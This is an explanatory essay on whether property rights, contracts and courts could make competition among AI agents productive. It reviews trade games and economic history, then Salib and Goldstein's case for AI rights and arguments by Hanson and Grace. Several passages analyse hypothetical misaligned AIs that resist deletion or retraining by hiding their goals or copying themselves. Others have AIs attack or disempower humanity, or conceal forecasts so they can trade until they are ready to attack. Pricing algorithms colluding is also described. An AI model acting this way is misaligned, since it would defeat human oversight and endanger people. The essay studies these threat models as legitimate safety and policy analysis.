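# Can Property Rights and Legal Institutions Make Competition Among AI Agents Productive?

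## What property, contract and courts did for human competition, and where they failed

AI agents are computer programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, and firms have begun to let them search, negotiate, buy, sell and write software. As rival owners deploy more of them, the agents will compete for customers, money and computing power. Property rights, contracts and courts turned much of the self-interested competition among humans into productive exchange. It is an open question whether they could do the same for AI agents, and whether humans would need to hold the power to enforce them.

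A property right is a claim to use, keep and sell something, backed by someone who can make others respect it. A contract is an agreement in which each party promises the other something, often so that they can exchange goods, work or money at different times. Third-party enforcement is when a body outside the deal, such as a court, holds the parties to their promises. Enforcement power is the practical ability to detect a breach, judge it and impose the sanction. An agency with too few inspectors may lack that ability even if a legislature has granted it the power on paper. An exchange is positive-sum when it leaves the parties better off in total, even if it harms outsiders. Such harm is a large part of the case against unrestrained competition.

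### Trade with and without a court

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026, *Virginia Law Review*) uses a game between one buyer and one seller to explain what a court adds. The seller has goods worth 1 to her. The buyer also starts with 1, but he values the goods at 6 and could pay 3 for them. If they trade, each ends up with 3, and the total rises from 2 to 6 although nobody has produced anything new. But one of them may have to perform first, and the other can then walk away without performing. In the table, the buyer's payoff comes first and the seller's second.

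| What happens | Without a court | With a court |
|---|---|---|
| Neither performs | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Seller delivers, buyer does not pay | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Buyer pays, seller does not deliver | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Both perform | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Without a court, the buyer does better by not paying, whatever the seller does: he gets 5 instead of 3 if the goods arrive, and 1 instead of 0 if they do not. The seller likewise does better by not delivering, whatever the buyer does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by defecting even though both would prefer mutual cooperation. Traders who foresee the outcome will not bother to bargain, so the four units of value that the exchange would have created are lost, even without any violence. Handing over goods and money at the same moment solves the problem at a market stall, but it does little for credit, advance orders or a year's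 work. Salib and Goldstein note that such workarounds severely narrow the range of possible agreements.

With a court, a seller who has delivered and received nothing can sue. The judge orders the buyer to pay damages, usually the agreed price, plus some of the costs of the lawsuit, and both end up with 2. If the seller delivers, the buyer now gets 3 by paying and 2 by refusing. If she does not, he gets 2 by paying and 1 by refusing. Performing is the better choice either way, so in the model both perform because they expect a judgment if they don't, and nobody goes to court. This assumes that the court corrects every breach. With the same payoffs, if it failed to correct more than one breach in three, cheating a partner who had performed would again be the better choice.

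A right to make contracts is also of little use by itself. Salib and Goldstein argue that it must come with a right to own property, including money, because a seller gains nothing from a payment that anyone may seize the next day. It must come with protection from violence too, because an offer from a party that may destroy the other at will is closer to a threat. Private law supplies this protection through tort, which lets victims sue for harm.

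### Reputation in place of a court

The same two traders can reach the 3, 3 outcome without a court if they expect to meet again. Suppose they trade every season, and a trader who is cheated never trades with the cheater again. Let δ, the discount factor, be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round counts compared with this one. Dealing honestly for ever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). Cheating once is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Honesty is worth at least as much as cheating when δ is one half or more. A trader therefore has reason to deliver if they care enough about next season and are likely enough to still be trading then.

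One merchant's future business may not be enough, however, to keep an agent in a distant port honest. A group of merchants that shares information can offer more. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, attributed this solution to the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They needed agents abroad to sell their goods, and those agents could embezzle the proceeds. Using historical records and a simple game-theoretic model, Greif argued that the traders formed a coalition whose members would not employ anyone who had cheated another member, so an agent who cheated one merchant lost the business of all of them. An agent who cheated a known cheater did not count as a cheater himself, so a dishonest trader also lost his protection when he needed agents of his own. The traders' common origin determined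 who belonged to the group, and their commercial and social ties spread the news of cheating.

Edwards and Ogilvie reject this reading of the records in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*. They argue that none of the examples cited as evidence of a coalition shows that one existed, and that the traders used the formal legal system to enforce agency agreements in long-distance trade. They accept that some of the merchants had a network of trusted associates, but say it was not exclusive and had no clear membership. Greif replied in *The Maghribi traders*, where he went through the disputed examples one by one and argued that his critics were wrong about each.

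The two sides agree that reputation helped deter cheating but disagree about whether it was enough on its own, a question that bears on any proposal to let AI agents trade without courts. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, the best-known historical case of long-distance commerce without legal enforcement was in fact backed by legal enforcement. Even if Greif is right, merchants had to know who belonged to the group, recognise a cheater in another port, and hear about him in time.

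### Protection from the ruler

A state strong enough to make a buyer pay can also take the seller's earnings. Economists call this expropriation, the taking of property without consent or compensation. Salib and Goldstein cite the historian Pieter Emmer on how it harmed commerce in early modern Portugal. The Inquisition seized all its victims' assets, used the money to find more victims, and knew that merchants of Jewish descent were often rich. A foreign creditor could not recover a loan once his Portuguese debtor was in prison, so foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones. Trade suffered even though the merchants intended to keep their promises.

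Acemoglu and Johnson (2005), in *Unbundling Institutions*, tried to measure whether this sort of failure does more damage than weak contract law. They distinguished "property rights institutions", which protect citizens against the government and powerful elites, from "contracting institutions", which govern dealings between ordinary citizens. They measured the first mainly with a seven-point score of how far a country's political rules constrain its executive. They measured the second with an index of how many formal steps a creditor must go through in court to collect on a bounced cheque worth 5 percent of annual income per head, along with two measures based on a larger commercial debt.

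Rich countries tend to have both kinds of institution, and wealth may produce good institutions as well as result from them. Acemoglu and Johnson therefore studied former European colonies, where history had shifted the two kinds separately. Former British colonies inherited the common law, and their courts scored about two points lower on the index of formality, which averaged 3.8 among former colonies. British origin made almost no difference to constraints on the executive. Those depended on how Europeans had colonised. Where settlers died in large numbers, colonisers set up regimes to extract wealth, and the successor states still have weaker checks on their rulers. Acemoglu and Johnson used these two historical differences to isolate the effect of each kind of institution in samples of 50 to 61 countries.

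A one-standard-deviation improvement in constraints on the executive raised log income per head by 1.9 standard deviations, investment as a share of output by 1.2 and private credit by 1.4. After controlling for those constraints, court formality had no significant effect on any of the three. Its estimated effect on income was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.24, and had the wrong sign, since it implied that more cumbersome courts went with slightly higher incomes. Only the size of the stock market responded to contracting institutions.

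These are large claims to rest on a few dozen countries. The income estimate implies that each extra point on the seven-point scale multiplies income per head by about 2.7, whereas an ordinary regression gives an increase of a little over a third. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute such gaps to crude measures, which pull ordinary estimates toward zero. The design also works only if settler deaths and legal origin affect incomes today solely through institutions. With a standard error of 0.24, the results don't rule out moderate harm from bad courts. The broad ranking has nonetheless held up in at least one later attempt. *Further Unbundling Institutions* (Braunfels, 2016), which also studied former colonies, separated political institutions from those that protect property. It found strong effects for political institutions, some evidence for property rights and no positive effect for contracting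 institutions.

Acemoglu and Johnson's explanation is that private parties can often work around a bad court. A lender who doubts that he can collect will charge more interest, demand collateral or lend only to customers he has known for years. World Bank figures that they cite put the cost of enforcing a simple commercial debt in the Dominican Republic at over 440 percent of annual income per head, and the time at 495 days, against less than 12 percent and 50 days in New Zealand. Nobody can write a similar workaround into a contract with the ruler, because the ruler enforces contracts. For competition among AI agents, this makes the quality of the commercial courts somewhat less important and restraints on whoever has power over those courts somewhat more important. But the lender's substitutes rely on knowing the borrower and expecting him to be around next year, which may not be possible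 with AI agents.

### Where lawful competition still did harm

A court that enforces every contract perfectly can leave a society poorer. Suppose each completed sale in the table above also cost a neighbour 5, say through smoke from the seller's workshop. The buyer and seller would still gain 4 between them, and the court would still enforce the sale, but the three people together would be worse off by 1. Tort suits and regulation exist partly to make people bear the costs they impose on others, and they succeed only where the neighbour can identify the source and has somewhere to complain.

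Cartels are a related problem, except that the victims are customers. If two sellers agree to keep prices high, both gain, but each is tempted to undercut the other, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. The law in many countries leaves them in it by refusing to enforce price-fixing agreements and by punishing those who make them. But reputation can sustain cartels as well as honest trade. Sellers who meet often and can see each other's prices may keep them high without any court.

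Software can evidently learn to collude. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, review experiments in which separate pricing algorithms reached prices above the competitive level in repeated price-setting games. They also cite real-world evidence from German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. Researchers are still studying why this happens. One proposal is that the algorithms explore too few alternatives while learning, so they never discover the gain from undercutting, and that forcing them to explore brings prices down. If so, some of this collusion comes from a fault in the learning process, and a regulator might be able to correct it there.

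The governments that write the rules can also compete with one another. In a race to the bottom, rivals drop a costly standard because those who keep it are at a disadvantage. The rivals may be firms, but in the classic version they are governments. One country relaxes its rules to attract investment, others lose business and follow, and all of them end up with weaker rules than they would have chosen together. The governments face the same prisoner's dilemma as the buyer and the seller, often with no court above them.

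Labour standards provide some of the better evidence of a race to the bottom. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards*, followed 135 countries over 17 years and found that a cut in standards elsewhere went with a cut at home. The link was clearer in the enforcement of labour laws than in the laws themselves. A government that wants to attract factories can leave its labour code as it is and send out fewer inspectors. A 2011 draft, with a different sample of 148 developing countries over 18 years, shows the same pattern. The correlation would also be positive if governments were raising standards in step, so it is stronger evidence that countries respond to one another than that standards fell.

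The evidence for regulatory competition in general is much weaker. Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, surveyed research on labour regulation, environmental protection, corporate governance, and banking and finance. A race requires that firms move across borders in response to differences in regulation, and that governments set their rules to influence those moves. Carruthers and Lamoreaux concluded that both conditions hold only in rare circumstances. If races were common, one would expect to find them in corporate governance, because an American company can incorporate in a state where it does little business, and moving a legal domicile is far cheaper than moving a factory. The survey also covers labour, so it tempers what one should conclude from Davies and Vadlamannati. Governments may well watch each other's standards without a full cycle in which firms move and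 governments respond.

In *The Race to the Middle*, Magnuson gives several reasons why American states tend to converge on moderate rules instead of racing to the bottom. Corporations ask for rules they already know, rules that fit with those of other states become more useful as more states adopt them, and states near the mainstream run less risk of federal intervention. Only the last reason depends on a higher authority. Swire, a legal scholar, made a similar point about pollution. He accepted that critics had raised cogent objections to the earlier race-to-the-bottom claims, but argued that competition among the states would still be likely to fail significantly if Washington repealed its minimum environmental standards. The scarcity of races within the United States may therefore owe something to federal power, even if it is rarely used, and does not show how states would behave without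 it.

### What the institutions took for granted

Human institutions developed among people who had lasting identities, a condition lawmakers seldom had to write down. Reputations and court judgments have to affect the party that broke the promise, and a human trader who changes his name still has the same face, memory and wants. Hadfield and Koh describe ways in which AI agents may differ. An agent might choose what to remember, leave messages for its later self, or even change its own preferences in the middle of a game to serve its present aims better. Its developer might also reprogram it. A counterparty that has learned to trust such an agent may therefore know little about how it will behave a week later.

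The difference can also help cooperation. AI agents may be able to read one another's source code and base their moves on it. Hadfield and Koh cite the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, who showed in 2004 that programs with this ability can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. In the trade game, the buyer's program would pay if it could see that the seller's program delivers to buyers like itself, and the seller's program would deliver if it could see that the buyer's program pays sellers like itself. This needs no court, reputation or second meeting, but each side must be sure that the code it has read is the code that will run.

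Courts also assumed that a wrongdoer has something to lose. The payoffs of 2, 2 in the table depend on the loser of the lawsuit being able to pay. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it owns too little for a fine or a damages award to deter it. AI systems are currently an extreme case. They legally own nothing, cannot make enforceable contracts of their own, and, as Salib and Goldstein stress, their owners may take whatever they earn. Any penalty has to fall on the principal, the person or firm the agent acts for, and it deters only to the extent that the principal can control the agent.

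Courts may also be too slow for AI agents. A 50-day wait for a judgment, as in New Zealand, is tolerable if the defendant can do only limited harm in that time. Software that trades continuously could repeat the same breach against a great many counterparties before the first of them had a hearing. The news that merchants relied on to exclude cheaters would also have to travel much faster. Faster courts or automatic penalties might close some of the gap, but they would leave less time to find out what happened.

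The remaining assumption is that no party can overpower the court. People differ in strength, but seldom by so much that one of them can defeat everyone else together, so a court backed by a state can bind almost any private person. Courts have always had more trouble binding the state itself. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans and very capable AI systems could sign a contract not to attack each other, but that it would be worthless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to hear a claim and nobody left to bring one. They think ordinary trade could still give both sides a reason to keep the peace. In any single bargain, though, a party that can overpower the court faces the payoffs in the first column of the table, where keeping both the goods and the money is worth 5.

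## The case that trade under law gives AIs a reason to keep the peace

A party strong enough to defeat the courts may still leave them in place if it expects to earn more from years of trade than from one robbery. Salib, who teaches law at the University of Houston, and Goldstein, who teaches philosophy at the University of Hong Kong, base their case for AI rights on this possibility. They worry that advanced AI could destroy or permanently disempower humanity, and to reduce that danger they would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. Their proposal requires only that the systems pursue goals and respond to incentives, whether or not they can suffer.

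The argument is about misaligned AIs, which pursue goals their makers or users do not want. These AIs can also predict what others will do and plan around it, and they are strong enough that either they or humanity could win a fight. Salib and Goldstein expect the leading AI companies to build such systems, because the companies want capable agents and nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the goals its makers intend.

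### Why the present law invites a fight

The law treats AI systems as property, so a company may copy, alter, confine or delete its own. Salib and Goldstein argue that a company will want to delete or retrain any system whose goals differ noticeably from its own, just as software firms already retire faulty versions. An AI that shares 40 percent of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80 percent. But deletion or retraining would stop the AI from reaching its goals, so it has reason to resist, perhaps by hiding those goals or copying itself to other machines. If the company caught it, the police, the courts and perhaps the army would back the company. An AI that resists one company should therefore expect to fight everyone, and a half-hearted attempt would only bring reprisals. The company gets a better product by shutting the system down, while other people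 bear most of the danger of retaliation.

Salib and Goldstein reduce this to a game between two players, humans and AIs. For humans, attacking means shutting the AIs down, retraining them or taking complete control of them. For AIs, it means anything that would stop humans from pursuing their own aims. In the table, the AIs' payoff comes first.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
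| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If its opponent attacks, a side gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If its opponent holds back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back too. Each side therefore attacks, whatever it expects the other to do, and they end up with 2,000 between them instead of the 6,000 they would have had if both had held back. This is the same prisoner's dilemma that the buyer and the seller faced, with much higher stakes.

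The payoffs reflect the assumptions that the winner of a one-sided attack takes the resources the loser would have used, that fighting destroys some of those resources, and that it is better to strike than to defend. Much of the conclusion depends on these assumptions. If good defences cut the reward for a one-sided attack to 2,900, neither side would want to attack a peaceful opponent, and peace could hold without any new rights. Salib and Goldstein accept that other payoffs would produce a different game. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape, so a remedy that works there is more likely to work elsewhere.

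### Why threats and protections fall short

The usual legal response to dangerous conduct is to forbid it and punish offenders. Salib and Goldstein think this would fail with AIs, because a fine or prison sentence can't worsen the prospects of an AI that already expects its owner to delete it.

One could instead protect the AI, for example with a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed, while still letting its owner put it to work all day. In their model of this arrangement, an AI that obeys while humans exploit it gets 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting back. The humans get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. This produces a kind of peace, but it lasts only while humans exploit the AI, because if they left it alone, it would do better by attacking, getting 5,000 instead of 3,000.

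It also depends heavily on the assumed payoffs. Humans have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AIs, and they have to keep more than 3,000 or they would rather leave the AIs alone. They can do both when a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, but not when it is worth 4,000 or less, which includes the 3,999 that Salib and Goldstein try as an alternative. Nobody knows the real payoffs well enough to say which case applies.

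Their deeper objection is that such rights are zero-sum. When an AI gains protection, its owner loses work or computing power, so humans always have a reason to take the right back, and a strategic AI would know this. If humans also expect AIs to grow stronger, they have a reason to attack while they are still ahead. Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who thought Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power had made war inevitable.

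### How small trades change the sums

Trade does not have this defect, because each exchange leaves both sides better off. A court can also enforce an ordinary sale, unlike a treaty not to attack. An AI might buy computing time from a company and pay for it with a vaccine design. If either side cheated, the courts would still be working and could hear the claim. Salib and Goldstein stress that an AI could gather resources this way one purchase at a time, without having to seize them all at once. Under present law, however, an AI can neither enforce such a deal nor keep the proceeds.

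In Salib and Goldstein's model, the players meet repeatedly and choose each time whether to trade or to attack. A completed trade gives each of them 3, as in the game between the buyer and the seller, and then they meet again. An attack gives the same payoffs as in the table above and ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 it would get from a surprise attack. They conclude that self-interest would lead humans to uphold the AIs' rights and AIs to leave humans in place.

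In *44*, a June 2025 interview with Salib for the podcast AXRP, Filan raised reputation as an alternative to courts. Salib agreed that ordinary commerce relies heavily on reputation, but said that reputation builds on law. A good reputation among customers, he said, would not stop an owner from emptying an AI's wallet, because under present law the coins already belong to the owner.

There is some evidence that trade makes human groups less likely to fight. Salib and Goldstein cite a survey by Barbieri and Schneider of research on relations between countries, which found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. They also cite an experiment by Jha and Shayo in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. The experiment is better evidence of cause and effect, since peaceful neighbours also tend to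 trade more. We can't learn much from either about how a partner would act if it might one day have no use for the other side's work.

### Testing the number 1,667

Salib and Goldstein count a trade in the distant future the same as a trade today. They say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That is true only if the discount is very small. With a discount factor of δ per trade, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), as it was for the buyer and the seller. This sum is finite, and no number of trades can exceed it.

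| Discount factor per trade | Value of trading for ever |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 300 |
| 0.999 | 3,000 |
| 0.9994 | 5,000 |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 |

Peace is worth as much as a surprise attack only if the discount factor, δ, is at least 0.9994. At 0.99, peace is worth far less than an attack, no matter how many trades follow. The discount factor also covers the chance that trade will stop for some other reason, such as one side no longer needing the other. Even if both sides were perfectly patient, that chance would have to be no more than 1 in 1,667 after each trade.

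That requirement may be less demanding than it looks, because AIs and humans might trade thousands of times a day, with hardly any time between trades. The incentive to keep the peace depends on how much a year of trade is worth compared with what an attacker could seize. If next year counts 95 percent as much as this year, trade worth 250 a year is enough to match the 5,000 an attacker could seize. If there is an even chance each year that trade will become worthless, it has to be worth 2,500 a year. Fast progress in AI could weaken the peace by raising that chance, even while it made each year's trade more valuable.

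The model understates the value of peace in one respect. It counts only the proceeds of trade and leaves out the 3,000 that each side would have had if left alone. If peace preserved that amount, trade would have to add only 2,000. That would take 667 trades without discounting, or a discount factor of 0.9985.

The model also favours peace because it fixes an attacker's total at 5,000, whatever the attacker has already earned. A player who trades 1,000 times and then attacks still ends with 5,000, as though it had handed back the 3,000 from its trades. More plausibly, an AI that had bought computing power would keep it after winning a war, and might also take the wealth that humans had built up from their side of the trades. If an attacker keeps its past earnings, they don't affect its decision, and at every point it compares the value of an attack with the value of future trade.

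This changes nothing if the future has no fixed end and the discount is small enough. But if both sides know when the last trade will take place, peace collapses. In the last round, a side gains 5,000 by attacking a peaceful partner and only 3 by trading, so each side attacks. Because both sides expect this, they have no future trade to protect in the round before, so they attack then. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they attack from the start. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation emerges only when the number of rounds is not fixed in advance.

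Yet in their appendix they find peace in a game of just three rounds. Each round of cooperation yields a player 4 and a surprise attack yields 10, so three rounds of trade give 12 and seem to beat war. This works only if a player who attacks in the third round loses the 8 it earned in the first two. If it kept them, it would finish with 18, and both sides would expect an attack.

Filan put a version of this problem to Salib. AIs will probably improve faster than humans, so humans might attack before the day they expect AIs to be able to take everything, and the AIs, foreseeing that, would attack earlier still. Salib said that one should be "medium worried". He agreed that if everyone could predict when a war would come, it would start today, but he replied that people, companies and countries mostly behave as if their dealings could continue indefinitely. The United States could seize Guatemala's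 natural resources, he said, but it buys coffee instead, because force is costly and the trade is likely to go on. He also thought that an end two million years away would not affect anyone's choices now, so the danger is an end that both sides can see coming within their planning horizon.

### Why law might still tip the balance

Even with endless trade and hardly any discounting of the future, mutual attack remains stable. An AI that expects humans to attack gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by offering to trade, and the same holds for humans. Rights have turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each side does best by cooperating only if the other cooperates too.

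Each side needs less confidence that the other is peaceful as continued trade becomes more valuable. Let R be the value of continued trade and p the probability that the other side is peaceful. Keeping the peace is then worth pR, and attacking is worth 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p), so peace is the better choice when p is at least 1,000/(R − 4,000). If trade is worth 5,001, just above the threshold in the model, a player needs to be 99.9 percent sure that the other is peaceful. At 6,000 it needs to be 50 percent sure, and at 10,000 about 17 percent.

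Salib and Goldstein argue that cooperation is also "risk-dominant", which roughly means that a player who has no idea what the other will do, and so gives each move even odds, should choose it. With these payoffs, that requires trade to be worth more than 6,000, so passing 5,000 is not enough. In their three-round example, the two choices tie. Trading for the full game yields 12 if the other side doesn't attack and 0 if it does, while attacking yields 10 or 2, so each averages 6. They are right that cooperation becomes the safer choice once trade is worth far more than war, but their examples do not reach that point.

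When both peace and war are stable, what each side believes about the other can decide the outcome. Salib and Goldstein argue that law can also act as a focal point, an outcome people settle on because each expects the others to. If a statute lets AIs own property, judges, police officers and company executives know how to treat them, and AIs know what to expect from those people. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while humans can still easily control the systems. Humans could otherwise keep everything such systems produce, so granting the rights would mean giving something up, which is more convincing than a promise.

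They answer the fear that humans could never withdraw early rights by predicting that, after a failed takeover, people would unite against sharing the world with AIs and the rights would be unlikely to stop them. But rights that humans can easily withdraw are weaker evidence that humans intend peace. Withdrawing them only after an attack could strengthen deterrence, though this would reassure a peaceful AI less if it could lose its rights because a different AI attacked.

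### Who the two players are

Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as one player and all humans as another, as models of war often treat countries. They justify grouping AIs this way by arguing that many copies of one system, with the same goals and the ability to coordinate, would act as a single decision-maker. They also think the first human-level system might discourage investment in others.

Rival companies may instead build several advanced systems with different goals. This could help keep the peace, because an AI that attacked alone would face both humans and the AIs profiting from trade with them. It could also make peace harder, because a single AI could start a war that most AIs did not want. Each AI would collect only its own earnings from trade, but an attack by any one might lead humans to shut down the rest.

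Humans don't act as a single player either. In his interview with Filan, Salib noted that countries sometimes go to war because a leader stands to gain even though the country as a whole does not. An AI company is in a similar position if it gains from deleting a system while others bear the risk. The proposal looks most like ordinary law, and is easiest to believe, in cases like this. A court could stop one company from destroying an AI or seizing its earnings long before there was anything like a war.

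Another problem is that shutting down an AI need not end trade, although in the model an attack by either side ends the game. AIs that wiped out humanity would have nobody left to sell them anything, whereas a company that deleted one system could build another, perhaps with goals closer to its own. Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans who survived a conflict might wisely choose not to build more dangerous AIs, which would cost them the trade. But if a company can replace a misaligned system that demands payment with an obedient one that works for nothing, it has little reason to value future trade with the first.

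### How strong an AI can be before the argument fails

Salib and Goldstein propose rights for "moderate-power" AIs, which they define as roughly human-level, with wide margins in both directions. Rights would make little difference to low-power AIs, which humans can control however far the AIs' goals diverge from their own. Rights would also do nothing about high-power AIs, which could defeat humanity with almost no losses and would gain almost nothing from trade.

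They use a simple example to explain why such an AI might prefer a deal. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each could then expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would do better with any split that gave each more than that. But if the AIs had a 90 percent chance of winning, they could expect 72 percent from a war and humans only 8 percent. A deal would still be possible, but only one that left humans with between 8 and 28 percent. Humans would still do better under peace than in a war, but the terms would get worse for them as AIs became stronger.

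Rights might make AIs stronger, because an AI that can earn money can buy computing power, research, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein answer that rights would increase the danger only if they turned a moderate-power AI into a high-power one. Without rights, they argue, a moderate-power AI would attack anyway, so at worst rights would only postpone the conflict. They concede that the later war could be far more destructive. Their answer depends on the earlier claim that war is close to certain without rights. If humans could keep a moderately strong AI peaceful in some other way, letting it grow rich could create a new danger.

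Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to AIs' rights. AIs could not improve their own abilities without human oversight, or spend their earnings on weapons or political influence. They would have to log how they used computing power and might have to give regulators copies of the numerical weights that make them up. Because an AI with property has something to lose, a court could fine it or bar it from certain markets. Penalties would depend on how far a breach helped the AI to escape control, since the breach might cause no visible harm at the time. AIs would also have no general right to privacy or to reproduce without oversight.

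The proposal would also have humans invest in defences. An off-switch that worked only some of the time would still make war less attractive to AIs, as would a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Losing that production would probably hurt AIs more than people, since most everyday computing uses ordinary chips. The proposal thus relies on trade to keep AIs peaceful, but also on humans being able to inspect AIs, punish them and damage what they need.

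### What humans would have to sell

Trade can keep the peace only as long as humans have something that AIs will pay for. At first this could be land, energy, computers and other resources, but humans can sell those only once. After that, they would have to sell their labour. Humans may stay better than AIs at some physical tasks for a while, but Salib and Goldstein expect that AIs will eventually do every job more efficiently. They argue that humans could still find work because of comparative advantage, the principle that it can make sense to buy a service from someone who is worse at it than you are.

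Their example is a tax lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, which would cost her $500 in lost fees. An accountant would need a full hour but charges only $300, so the lawyer hires the accountant. The same could be true of an AI with a limited supply of chips. Suppose a chip-hour is worth $100 to the AI when spent on its own goals, and controlling a robot to look after its servers for a day would take two chip-hours. Doing the job itself would cost the AI $200, so it gains by hiring a person for anything less. If the AI then becomes ten times better at its main work, each chip-hour is worth $1,000, and it would pay up to $2,000 for the same day's labour. A more capable AI could therefore be willing to pay people more.

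The argument requires the AI to be short of something that people do not need much of, such as AI chips, which nobody needs to stay alive. Salib and Goldstein accept that if the scarce resource were energy, which people also need, an AI would do better to take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a very capable AI would remove that limit, for example by developing fusion power, and be left short of chips instead.

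The wage might also be too low to live on. Suppose the AI also becomes much better at controlling robots, so that looking after the servers takes only one-fiftieth of a chip-hour. At $1,000 per chip-hour, doing the job itself now costs the AI $20, so it will not pay a person more than that. If food and housing cost $50 a day, the person still has a comparative advantage but cannot live on the wage. Competition among people who need work could push the wage even lower.

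At that point the AI's reason to keep the peace also disappears. The theory of comparative advantage compares trade with no trade, but a party that can use force can also take what the other side owns. Suppose the land and energy that support one worker are worth $50 a day to the AI. It would lose by destroying a worker who saves it $200 a day at little cost. If the worker saves it no more than $20 a day, it gains by taking the resources, unless the fight would cost too much.

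Filan also raised the problem of wages, and suggested that instructing humans might take a far more intelligent AI more effort than their work was worth. Salib granted both points. If far more people could do the work than AIs needed, he said, wages would fall to almost nothing "and everybody dies". He thought economists should study when this would happen. In the article, he and Goldstein give some reasons for hope: AIs might develop a taste for work done by humans, or invent tools that make people more productive. And when machines make most goods cheap, spending can shift towards services that still need slow human work, as it did when farming and manufacturing became more efficient. They accept that none of this is guaranteed.

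In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett, formerly a researcher at the institute Epoch AI, also argued for loosening human control. Filan named him as someone who had written that AI could plausibly push human wages below subsistence, though Filan had not read the argument. The two views are compatible, because an AI that can lawfully pursue its own goals has less to fear from its owner, and so less reason to rebel, whatever human labour is worth. But a free AI might still attack to take the resources that humans hold, and freedom to earn and invest could help it become strong enough to succeed. If wages did collapse, freedom alone would give it no reason to keep buying from people.

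Salib told Filan that the proposal does not need proof that human labour will stay valuable. But he said it matters a lot that human labour is not obviously going to lose its value, because both sides need to believe that profitable trade might continue indefinitely. Filan asked, half joking, whether people should then avoid studying the question, or at least keep the answer from the AIs. Salib preferred to use the early years of trade to shape what came later. For example, the first human-level AI might receive its rights on condition that it accepted rules to slow further AI progress. It might agree if it preferred a safe income to risking a war.

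The peace therefore depends partly on forecasts of when AIs will stop needing human workers, and the AIs would probably forecast this better than humans. An AI that worked out the date would have no reason to tell humans, and could go on trading until it was ready to attack. Humans might still own land, shares and power stations by then, and could live on the income without working. But the AIs would need some reason other than the value of human labour to respect that property, such as a fear that their own would be taken next.

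## The case that AIs would protect all property because any of them could be next

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued in 2009 that machines far abler than humans might still respect human property if both lived under the same law. He compared deciding which machines to live with to choosing a country to move to. Most people would want a country where they could prosper and the law kept thieves in check. Few would look for one whose inhabitants were weak or stupid, or check how the locals answered surveys about their values. Retirees would care less than other migrants whether anyone there needed their skills. Hanson thought humans would be like those retirees once machines had far surpassed them, so they should worry more about whether the machines obey the law than about whether they share human values.

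In *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010), Hanson wrote that strangers already live in peace through trade, contracts, law and treaties. To do so, they need to know what behaviour to expect from one another, but they don't need to want the same things. He argued that similar tastes can even cause trouble, since people who all want a sea view bid up its price. He recommended that humans and machines live intermingled, with the same institutions keeping the peace within and between the two groups.

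In a later post, *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson gave a reason why machines might uphold that law. He proposed strictly enforcing retirement and bequest contracts, which would let older generations save for themselves and pay younger ones to stay loyal. Once such contracts were deeply rooted in legal practice, later generations would hesitate to break them for fear of unravelling other contracts their own society relied on. He accepted that this would not work in every scenario.

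### When robbing humans would pay

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, at first doubted that law could restrain machines much more powerful than people. On a simple view, a machine should rob a person whenever the property, minus the cost of stealing it, is worth more than what the person would produce with it. If a field is worth 100 to the machine, the theft costs 10 and the farmer would produce 60, the machine gains 30 by taking the field. As machines improve, they can do more with the field, so robbing the farmer becomes more attractive.

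Grace changed her mind, at least in part, because this calculation includes only one machine and one person. In a large group, law works as a promise by nearly everyone to side with the victim whenever one party tries to dominate another. To rob a minority, plotters have to persuade a majority, measured by power, to break that promise at the same time. They have to approach people who could report them and who risk punishment even for keeping quiet. The more people they recruit, the more likely someone is to notice.

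If the plot succeeded anyway, the winners would belong to a smaller group with a record of robbing minorities, and everyone would find it easier to imagine the next robbery. Many of the first majority could expect to be in the next minority. Neither of these deterrents depends on human feeling, so Grace thought both could work on machines.

She also considered traits that people might have and machines lack, such as compassion and a habit of conforming. To judge how much compassion matters, she looked at people whom most others would not mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. It seemed to her that even they usually fare much better than they would without law, though she said she had not studied this closely.

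Grace worried mainly about a sharp dividing line between groups. If everyone can see who belongs to which group, each member of the stronger group can guess that the others will side with it, so nobody has to risk plotting. The robbers can also treat their victims as a special case, so the robbery frightens nobody else. She therefore thought humans would be safer among many kinds of machine, including mixtures of human and machine, than in a society with separate laws for humans and machines.

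### Property as something everyone expects

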